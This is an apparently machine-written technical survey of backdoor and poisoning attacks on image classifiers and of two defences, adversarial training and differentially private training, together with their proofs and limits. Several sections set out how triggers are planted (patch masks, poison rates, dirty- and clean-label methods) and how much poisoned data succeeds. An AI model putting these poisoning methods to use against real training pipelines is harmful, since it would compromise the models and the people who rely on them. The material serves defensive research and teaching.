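# Adversarial Training, Differential Privacy and Backdoors in Machine Learning

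## The attacks and the two training methods

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool with small, hostile changes to its inputs. Differentially private training limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model, and researchers developed it to protect the privacy of people in the training data. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and later switches on with a chosen pattern. Neither method was originally a defence against backdoors, but researchers have tried both because each restricts something a backdoor relies on.

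The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by the US standards agency NIST, lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Evasion means altering the input to a trained model. Poisoning means tampering with the training data, and a privacy attack is an attempt to extract information about that data. Adversarial training defends against evasion, and differential privacy defends against privacy attacks. A backdoor combines poisoning with an altered input, so neither defence fits it exactly.

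### How a classifier learns

Take a network that reads handwritten digits. Its input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels and its output is ten probabilities, one for each digit; the digit with the highest probability is its answer. The usual dataset for this task, MNIST, has about 6,000 training images of each digit. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers written θ. A loss function ℓ gives a small number when the network assigns high probability to the correct label y, and a large number when it does not. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

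$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead. The training program draws a small random batch of images and computes a gradient for each image, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. It averages the gradients over the batch, moves every weight a short step in the opposite direction, and repeats this with a new batch, typically thousands of times.

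*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) points out that SGD gives more weight to the gradients of images that the network gets wrong, so examples that are hard to classify have a large effect on the trained network. Attackers exploit this. They also hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the image to find which pixels to brighten or darken to make the network's answer worse.

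### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly at test time so that a trained model gets it wrong. The threat model defines which changes are allowed, and the perturbation budget r limits their size. For images, a common choice is to let each pixel change by at most r, which bounds the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation.

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tried it on an ordinary digit classifier with a budget of r = 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4%. That budget is generous, but it has a natural ceiling, because with more than 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey and no classifier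 could tell them apart.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs that a stated attack has altered within a stated budget, and the figure means little unless both the attack and the budget are given. Certified accuracy is stricter because it counts only the test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no attack within the budget can make the model misclassify them. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the model's predictions on many noisy copies of an input, is one way to obtain such a proof.

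### Data poisoning and backdoors

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes or adds training examples. Some attackers only want to make the model less accurate. According to Tsipras and colleagues, this tends to work on simple models such as linear classifiers, but a large network can memorize the bad examples and still do well on clean data. Other attackers want the model to get a few particular test inputs wrong. A backdoor attacker wants to control the model's output on any input by adding a trigger to it.

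*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the backdoor attack. It considers a user who pays an outside firm to train a network, checks its accuracy on a private set of test images and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. The trigger for the paper's digit-recognition network was either a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom-right corner of the image. That corner is always dark in ordinary images, so they never contain the trigger by accident. The attackers copied some training images, added the trigger, gave the copies false labels and trained the network on the copies and the originals together.

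Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, illustrate the scheme with a 5, a 0, a 4, a 1 and a 9, all with a patch in the corner and all relabelled "7". After training, a plain 4 still comes out as a 4, and a 4 with the patch comes out as a 7. Stamping the patch is simple arithmetic. If m is a mask with 1 at the patch's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and t holds the pattern, the stamped image is

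$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Because the attacker has changed the labels, this is a dirty-label attack.

Gu and colleagues tested the single-pixel backdoor trigger on all 90 pairings of a source digit with a false target. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a user who tests only on clean images will see nothing wrong. At most 0.09% of the triggered images did not get the attacker's label. In a second experiment, on US traffic signs, a yellow square the size of a Post-it note made the network classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then retrained backdoored networks from the same family on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might after downloading one. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, so part of the backdoor's effect survived the retraining.

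In *BadNets*, the attacker trains the model and may alter anything, including the weights. Neither adversarial training nor differential privacy helps there, since a dishonest trainer can leave the defence out. Both matter in the other common setting, where an honest trainer gathers data from sources that an attacker can reach. Tsipras and colleagues study this setting, as does *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which considers images and labels that practitioners crawl from the web.

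Anyone who inspects the training set can easily spot a 4 labeled "7". Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images by loss. They had poisoned 100 of the 50,000, and roughly 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss. An attacker who fears inspection will prefer a clean-label attack, which leaves the correct labels in place. To attack the digit classifier this way, the attacker would put the patch only on genuine 7s.

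The attack is difficult because a network can recognise a genuine 7 by its shape without relying on the patch. Weng and colleagues put a 3 by 3 pixel patch on 5% of the MNIST training images, all from the target class, which is about half of that class. With ordinary training, the patch then worked on only 17.2% of test images. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, had more success with a faint ramp of brightness across the whole image. When they put the ramp on 30% of the target digit's training images, the network classified between 49% and 73% of test images with the ramp as the target digit, across the four target digits they tabulate. A stronger ramp at test time raised this to between 87% and 92%. The attack weakened quickly when less than 20% of the class had the ramp. They compare this requirement with dirty-label attacks that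 need only 1% to 4% of the samples.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes three routes to a clean-label backdoor. One is to design a strong trigger, and the overview credits Alberti and colleagues with the first such attack. Tsipras and colleagues took another route and made the poisoned images harder to recognise. They perturbed each image with an adversarial attack against a separate model, or used an image generator to blend it part of the way towards another class, always mildly enough that the label still looked right. This made the shape less informative, so the patch became easier to learn. More recent attacks need far less poisoned data. The attack in *Narcissus* (2022) needs poisoned examples amounting to only 0.05% of the training set, and the attacker needs to know only some representative examples of the target class.

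The usual score for a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. Tsipras and colleagues define it so as to leave out inputs that belong to that class anyway:

$$\Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}\ \big|\ y \neq y_{\text{target}}\big]$$

where T adds the trigger. The exclusion matters. With ten equally common digits, a network that ignored the patch completely would otherwise show a success rate of about 10%, thanks to the real 7s. Definitions vary a little, too. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, count only test images from the one class that their attacker starts from, so a gap of a few points between their figures and another group's may come from the counting.

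### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training example with the worst version of it that an attack can find within the budget. In symbols,

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le r}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

For the inner maximum, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and looks for the altered image with the highest loss. For the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that make even that highest loss low. If the true maximum were small for an image, no allowed change could fool the network on it. Nobody knows how to compute the true maximum for a large network with a reasonable amount of computation, so the standard method is to approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For one digit, PGD works as follows.

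1. Start from a random point within the budget, that is, shift every pixel by a random amount no larger than r.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has now moved further than r from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and keep the final image.

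Mądry and colleagues used 40 rounds with α = 0.01 and r = 0.3 on MNIST. The training program then takes an ordinary SGD step on the weights, using the altered images and their original labels. Danskin's theorem justifies this step when the loss is smooth and the search has found the exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in their experiments.

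FGSM would take less computation because it uses a single step. But when large perturbations were allowed, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle only those examples and had no resistance to PGD. The case for PGD is also experimental. Runs from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images ended with similar losses and no outliers. Mądry and colleagues took this to suggest that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

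The adversarial training objective covers only changes inside the threat model, which excludes the backdoor's corner patch. A bright patch on a dark corner changes its pixels by nearly the full range from 0 to 1, about three times what r = 0.3 permits. A different threat model would allow different changes; Gao and colleagues, for example, also train against attacks that shift pixels around. The objective also treats every label as correct. If the training set contains a patched 4 labeled "7", adversarial training searches for the nearby image that the network is least likely to classify as a "7", then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies that image as a "7" too.

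### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Differential privacy is a property of a training algorithm, and it needs the algorithm to be random. Let M be the algorithm and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in at most one example. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Under differential privacy, adding, removing or altering one training example can multiply the probability that the finished weights fall in any given set by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Razmi and colleagues set δ to 0.00001.

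Suppose that D contains one patched 4 with the label "7" and D′ does not, and let S be the set of all networks that classify a particular patched test image as a 7. If training on D′ produces such a network 1% of the time, then with ε = 1, training on D produces one at most about 2.7% of the time. With ε = 10, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, nevertheless puts values up to 10 in its "reasonable" tier, reserves "strong" for 1 or less, and treats anything above 10 as weak to no formal protection. Its tiers concern anonymity in practice, and protection from poisoned data requires a stricter standard for ε. A backdoor also rarely depends on one image, and the guarantee for k examples together, called group privacy, is weaker.

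DP-SGD is the usual way to train a neural network with this property. It changes ordinary SGD in a few places:

1. Sample a batch. Every training example enters it independently with the same small probability q, so the batch size varies from step to step. This is Poisson sampling.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each example separately and clip it. If its length exceeds a fixed norm C, scale it down to length C; otherwise leave it alone: $\bar g_i = g_i\cdot\min(1,\ C/\|g_i\|_2)$.
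3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, divide by the expected batch size, and step the weights in the opposite direction.
4. Keep account of the privacy spent so far, and stop before the total passes the chosen ε.

Clipping limits the influence of any single example. A mislabelled image with a patch may produce a very large gradient, because the network gets it so wrong at first, but after clipping it can change the gradient sum by no more than C. The noise then obscures the remaining influence, and it affects all examples alike, including useful ones.

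The accounting step computes the total ε for the whole training run. Adding up the ε of every batch would give a total too large to mean anything after thousands of steps. *Lap2* (2026) explains that the original method, the moments accountant, gives a smaller total, which grows with the square root of the number of steps and in proportion to the share of the data in each batch. Later work tightened the bound for random batches, and *Lap2* says the version by Mironov and colleagues is still the best for this kind of noise. The clipping norm C affects how well the network learns but not ε. The noise scales with C, so doubling C doubles both the largest effect one example can have and the noise that hides it.

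### Which half of a backdoor each method touches

| Attack | Change to the training data | Change to the test input |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | none | small, within the budget r |
| Poisoning without a trigger | some examples altered or added | none |
| Backdoor | some examples carry the trigger | the trigger, added by the attacker |

Adversarial training deals with the right-hand column. It does nothing to find or discount poisoned examples. Differential privacy deals with the middle column. Its definition doesn't involve test inputs, so a model can satisfy it with a very small ε and still misclassify a digit after a tiny change of pixels. In principle, either method alone could stop a backdoor, because the patch has no effect if the poisoned images don't influence the weights or if the network gives the same answer with and without the patch. Whether adversarial training achieves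 this depends on how big the trigger is compared with r, and whether differential privacy does depends on how many poisoned examples there are compared with what ε can cover.

### Proofs, measurements and cases in use

Some claims about these methods rest on proofs and others on experiments. A proof covers every attack within its assumptions, including attacks that nobody has invented. Proofs came late for backdoor defences. *RAB* (2020) describes earlier defences as purely empirical and presents its certificate as the first against backdoor attacks.

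A proof also covers only the procedure it analyses. The usual ε for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, but many programs shuffle the data once per pass and cut it into equal batches, which is faster. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, proved that shuffling can give substantially weaker privacy than the Poisson figure indicates, and they criticise the common practice of shuffling while reporting that figure. A published ε may therefore be a proven bound for a different algorithm from the one used in training. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) studies the same mismatch by auditing, which means attacking trained models to see how much they leak. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) finds that many large implementations still use shuffled batches.

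Researchers evaluate attacks and defenses by running known attacks and counting how often they succeed. The digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially scored 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The network and the perturbation budget were the same each time, but each attack searched more thoroughly than the last. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a measured attack success rate is a lower bound, because a better attack may do more damage. For example, *Narcissus* planted a clean-label backdoor by poisoning 0.5% of a class, although the 2019 results of Barni and colleagues could have been read as evidence that such backdoors need a fifth of one.

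In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, photographed it, and fed the picture to a network they had backdoored themselves. The network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. This was not an observation in use, which would require someone to find a backdoor that a real attacker had planted in a working system.

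## What has been proved about adversarial training and robust classifiers

The one theorem that supports adversarial training covers a single step of training. Nobody has proved a comparable result about the finished network. Proofs about finished networks come from other methods, mainly interval bound propagation and randomized smoothing.

### The gradient at the worst image

For one image x with label y, write φ(θ) for the inner maximum of the adversarial training objective, the worst-case loss that the trainer wants to lower. The worst image depends on the weights, so changing the weights may also change which image is worst. It is therefore not obvious that a gradient computed at the current worst image points the right way. Mądry and colleagues rely here on Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s. If the loss is smooth in the weights and exactly one image x* attains the maximum, then

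$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^*),\,y\big)$$

At the current weights, the worst-case loss and the loss at the worst-case input x* have the same gradient with respect to the weights. The trainer can therefore hold x* fixed, compute the gradient there and step against it. Unless the gradient is zero, a small enough step lowers the worst-case loss.

Mądry and colleagues also state a corollary without the "exactly one" condition, in which the gradient at any of several equally bad images gives a direction of descent. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* that the corollary is false. One of them, Cevher, gives a counterexample with a single weight θ in the lecture *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The attacker picks a number u between −1 and 1, and the loss is θu, so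 the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every u ties for worst. If the search returns u = 1, the gradient is 1 and the trainer lowers θ, which raises the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had proved that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction. That inference fails when there are ties, because a step that lowers the loss for u = 1 raises it for u = −1.

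Near-ties are common in real networks. When Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points, the runs ended with similar losses but at images about as far apart as random points within the budget. Latorre and colleagues therefore collect several adversarial examples for each image and combine their gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as looking for the weighted combination that best approximates the steepest descent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the method made robustness rise faster early in training for networks with smooth activation functions. Plain PGD training still did better for networks with the more usual ReLU activations and batch normalization, and Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory cannot explain why.

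### What an approximate maximum leaves open

Danskin's theorem requires a global maximum, but PGD finds a local one. Mądry and colleagues suggest considering only a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. The theorem then applies to an attacker confined to that region, and the training step lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found, though it may raise the loss at others. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the gradient at a suboptimal point is zero, so training stops even though the worst-case loss could still fall.

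PGD also cannot prove that a trained network is robust. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If the maximum loss over all allowed changes to an image were below ln 2, about 0.69, the correct class would have more than half the probability on every changed image, which would prove the network robust there. But PGD returns the loss of one allowed image, which is only a lower bound on the maximum however long the search runs, and a proof needs an upper bound.

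Even if Mądry and colleagues are right that other gradient-based attacks would do little better than PGD, an attacker can search by other means. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small network and a handwritten 8. With r = 0.1, 200 steps and 10 random restarts, PGD found no image that the network misclassified. An exhaustive search with the same r found an image that the network classified as a 2.

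PGD also maximizes cross-entropy, while the defender cares about misclassification. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, the paper behind Cevher's lecture, point out that the image with the highest cross-entropy need not be misclassified. Suppose there are three classes and the attack can choose between two images. On the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.34 and each rival 0.33, so it classifies the image correctly with a loss of 1.08. On the second, it gives the correct class 0.45 and one rival 0.55, so it misclassifies the image, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy picks the first image, so the network trains on that one instead of the one it misclassifies.

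Their remedy is to attack each wrong class separately, by maximizing its score minus the score of the correct class. They prove that if the largest of these differences is positive, the image that produces it is an adversarial example, and otherwise none exists within the perturbation budget. This would be a complete test if one could compute the maxima exactly, but gradient search only approximates them, so in practice the method is an attack with a better objective. On CIFAR-10, training against this attack gave about the same robustness as standard adversarial training and avoided robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images gets worse late in training.

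### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which a search for adversarial images cannot provide. It computes a range for each activation in the network that is wide enough to cover every allowed change to the input image.

Take a neuron with two input pixels, $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.4$, and a budget of r = 0.1. The neuron computes $a=2x_1-x_2$. On the unaltered image a is 0.8. The attacker can move $2x_1$ by at most 0.2 and $x_2$ by at most 0.1, so a can move by at most 0.3 and must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The signs of the weights don't affect the width, because the attacker can raise one pixel and lower the other. For a whole layer with weight matrix W and biases b, the midpoints μ and half-widths h of the intervals become

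$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad h' = |W|\,h$$

where |W| has every weight replaced by its absolute value. An activation function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, never reverses the order of two numbers, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of each interval. Here both ends are positive and nothing changes.

The interval is exact for one neuron, but the method becomes loose when two neurons share inputs. Suppose a is the score of the correct class and a second neuron computes the score of a rival, $b=x_1-x_2+0.2$. On the clean image b is 0.4, and its interval runs from 0.2 to 0.6. The lowest a is 0.5 and the highest b is 0.6, so the intervals overlap and the method cannot certify the answer. But $a-b=x_1-0.2$, which lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so the correct class wins on every allowed image. The lowest a occurs when both pixels are 0.5, while the highest b needs pixels of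 0.7 and 0.3, and no single image has both.

Gowal and colleagues remove this slack by subtracting the scores algebraically before computing the last interval, but slack from earlier layers remains and builds up. Interval bounds can therefore fail to certify a robust network, though they never certify one that an allowed perturbation can fool. They are often too wide to prove anything about a network trained in the ordinary way.

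Gowal and colleagues train the network so that its intervals become tight. For each image, they take the worst scores the intervals allow, with the correct class at its lowest and every other class at its highest, and add the loss on these scores to the ordinary loss. Training starts with only the ordinary loss and a budget of zero, then slowly raises both the budget and the weight of the worst-case term. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two passes through the network. In 2018 this method gave a certified accuracy of about 92% on MNIST at r = 0.3 but only 32% on CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255.

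### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does not look inside the network. It takes any classifier f, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of the input, and asks which class f would return most often over all such noisy copies. That class is the answer of a new, smoothed classifier g. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing this answer. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability that f returns the top class on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Then g gives the same answer for every perturbation shorter than

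$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.25, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

The radius is an ℓ2 length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An attacker with a budget of 0.32 can change one pixel by 0.32, or a hundred pixels by 0.032 each. This budget isn't comparable with the ℓ∞ budget of r = 0.3 used on MNIST, which allows all 784 pixels to change by 0.3 at once, a change with an ℓ2 length of 8.4.

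With two classes, the proof is short. Think of the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. When the attacker shifts the image by a vector v, the whole cloud shifts by v. The defender knows only that f assigns at least 90% of the original cloud to class A, so Cohen and colleagues look for the classifier that fits this fact and assigns as little as possible of the shifted cloud to A. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best test for telling two distributions apart, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. It still assigns A the share

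$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|v\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which falls to one half when the length of v reaches $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, here 0.32. The true f cannot do worse than this. It could be this very classifier, however, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. Mathematicians call such a bound tight.

Since f is a neural network, nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They draw 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to put a lower bound on its probability, then set $p_B$ to $1-p_A$. The procedure abstains if the lower bound is under one half. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius, because certifying 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 copies even when f gives the same class on every one. More noise allows larger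 radii but hides more of the image, so accuracy falls.

The guarantee applies only to g, and f on its own is as easy to fool as before. The method works with networks of any size or design. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 49% of test images at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. No other certified defence had worked on ImageNet.

### PixelDP and the link to privacy

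Lecuyer and colleagues introduced this defence under the name PixelDP, and their proof used differential privacy. Where DP-SGD compares training sets that differ in one example, PixelDP compares images that differ by at most a given ℓ2 length. The randomized algorithm consists of adding noise and classifying. If it is (ε, δ)-differentially private for that length, then an attack within it cannot change the class probabilities much:

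$$p_A' \ge e^{-\varepsilon}(p_A-\delta),\qquad p_B' \le e^{\varepsilon}p_B+\delta$$

where the primes mark the probabilities after the attack. The answer is safe as long as the lower limit for A stays above the upper limit for B. A standard formula for Gaussian noise then turns each choice of ε and δ into a length, and the defender takes the choice that gives the longest.

Cohen and colleagues restate the PixelDP bound in their own notation. For σ = 0.25, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the best choice of ε is about 0.95 and of δ about 0.065. These give a certified radius of about 0.098, less than a third of the 0.32 given by the Neyman–Pearson argument. At a distance of 0.098, the privacy argument guarantees that only about 32% of the noisy copies are assigned to class A, while the Neyman–Pearson argument guarantees 81%. Both arguments apply to the same smoothed classifier, so the gap comes from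 the looser PixelDP proof. Li and colleagues had already improved on PixelDP with tools from information theory before Cohen and colleagues found the exact radius without using differential privacy.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) attributes the weaker bounds to coarse descriptions of privacy, such as a single pair (ε, δ). Every noise mechanism satisfies the definition of differential privacy for many such pairs, and its privacy profile is the curve that gives the smallest δ for each ε. The paper restores the connection by proving that the full profile contains the same information as the hypothesis test behind Cohen's radius. This equivalence matters most for combinations of different random steps, because the hypothesis test becomes hard to compute, while privacy researchers already have numerical methods for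 combining profiles.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Adversarially trained networks usually do worse on clean images, and several theorems ask whether that is unavoidable.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) constructs a distribution on which robustness and accuracy conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is tiny, say 3/√d. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all of them has the right sign more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 2η can shift all the weak means from ηy to −ηy, so the average usually has the wrong sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95%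 accurate with or without the attack, provided that 2η is too small to flip that feature.

No classifier can have both 99% clean accuracy and robustness to this attack. After the attack, an example of class +1 whose strong feature is correct has the same distribution as a clean example of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that correctly labels nearly all such clean examples −1 must therefore also label nearly all the attacked examples −1, which is wrong. In general, if the strong feature is correct with probability p (at least one half) and the clean error is e, robust accuracy is at most ep/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 and a clean error of 1%, this bound is 19%.

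Schmidt and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), prove that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one. In their model, the two classes are Gaussian clouds around opposite centres in d dimensions. For suitable settings, a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. To learn one that is robust to a fixed change per feature, any algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of d. A good robust classifier exists in this model, but limited data makes it hard to find. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, show that for a class of perturbations that people can see, adversarial training helps when there is enough data but can leave the model less robust than ordinary training when there is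 too little.

Zhang and colleagues took a more practical approach in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), the paper that introduced a training method called TRADES. They split the robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly when clean but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary within the budget. If a model gets 10 of 100 clean images wrong and an attacker can flip another 25, its robust error is 35%. TRADES replaces both the natural error and the boundary error with smooth losses. It trains the network to classify clean images correctly and to give similar outputs for an image and its worst perturbed version, with a weight that sets the balance. The equation holds for every classifier, but lowering one error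 need not raise the other, and on some distributions both can be zero.

Yang and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that common image datasets are of this kind. In several datasets they measured, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, even the closest images from different classes were more than twice the usual budget apart. When images of different classes are more than 2r apart, a rule that gives each point the label of the nearest example is accurate and robust on those examples, because a perturbation smaller than r leaves an image closer to its original than to any image of another class. The distribution in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* lacks this separation because its weak features overlap.

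The reply refutes the claim that natural images force a trade-off, at least at the usual perturbation sizes. It doesn't provide a way to learn the good classifier, because the nearest-example rule in the argument uses the correct labels of the test images. Yang and colleagues attribute the observed loss of accuracy to training methods that fail to produce smooth enough functions or that generalize poorly from the training set. This is compatible with the result of Schmidt and colleagues, in which a good robust classifier also exists but takes many examples to learn.

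In 2025 Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, replaced bounds of this sort with exact formulas for linear classifiers. The formulas describe what adversarial training learns in the limit where the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow together in a fixed ratio. The paper also identifies which directions in the data carry a steeper trade-off between generalization and robustness. The trade-off therefore depends on how the attacker's allowed changes align with the structure of the data, so one answer is unlikely to hold for all datasets. It is not yet known whether the formulas carry over to deep networks.

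### The training data as given

All these results take the training data and its labels as given. Interval bounds and smoothing certify a network after training, and the theorems on accuracy assume that examples are drawn from the distribution of interest without tampering.

Cohen's theorem holds for any classifier f, including one with a backdoor. Suppose an attacker has trained a digit classifier to answer "7" whenever a corner patch is present, and it does so on 90% of noisy copies of a patched 4. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier has a valid certificate of radius 0.32 for the answer "7". The certificate for the clean 4 usually won't help, because the trigger is too large. Changing one pixel from black to white is a change of length 1, and adding a white 3 by 3 patch to a black corner is a change of length 3. If a trigger did fit inside the radius around a clean 4, it could not change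 the smoothed classifier's answer. But the radius depends on how often f recognizes noisy copies of that 4, and someone who controls part of the training data can influence that rate too.

A proof that bounds this influence has to cover the training procedure as well as the finished network. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies smoothing to the training labels. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) jointly randomizes which training examples are used, their pixels and labels, and the test image.

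## What has been proved about differential privacy and poisoned data

The guarantee of differential privacy extends from one training example to several at once, but it weakens exponentially as their number grows. Later certificates bound the damage from poisoning more tightly. On standard image datasets, they can cover tens of poisoned examples out of tens of thousands, or a few hundred if the attacker can alter each poisoned image only slightly.

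### Group privacy

Let $D_0$ be the clean training set. An attacker who changes k examples one at a time passes through the sets $D_1, D_2, \ldots, D_k$. Each set differs from the one before it in a single example, so the definition of differential privacy applies to every step. After two steps it gives

$$\Pr[M(D_2)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\big(e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_0)\in S]+\delta\big)+\delta$$

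Every further step multiplies the whole right-hand side by e^ε and adds another δ. After k steps the bound is

$$\Pr[M(D_k)\in S]\ \le\ e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_0)\in S]+\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

This is group privacy. The factor on the probability has grown from e^ε to e^(kε), and the allowance δ has grown too.

Let S be the set of networks that classify a particular patched 4 as a "7", and suppose that clean training produces a network in S 1% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and 10 poisoned examples, the factor is e^1, or about 2.7. Poisoned training then produces a network in S at most 2.7% of the time, plus the δ term, which adds less than 0.02 percentage points when δ = 0.00001. This guarantee holds whatever the attacker puts into the 10 examples.

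With ε = 1 and 500 poisoned examples, which would be 1% of a training set of 50,000, the factor is e^500, or about 10^217. Even if clean training produced a bad network only once in 10^200 runs, the bound would be far above 100% and so would rule nothing out. If clean training produces a bad network 1% of the time, the bound at the same ε exceeds 100% from the fifth poisoned example on. Keeping the factor at 2.7 for 500 examples would require ε = 0.002, while *How to DP-fy ML* already calls ε = 1 strong.

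A bound above 100% does not mean that the attack works, only that this proof cannot exclude it.

### The attacker's expected loss

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used group privacy to bound what an attacker can achieve on average. Their attacker knows the full training set and the training algorithm, including the distribution of its noise, but not the random numbers it will draw. The attacker may change, add or delete up to k examples. A cost function C scores each trained model, and lower scores are better for the attacker. C might be the distance from a model the attacker wants, or the loss on a few chosen test inputs, measured against the answers the attacker wants. The attacker tries to minimise J, the average of C over the randomness of training.

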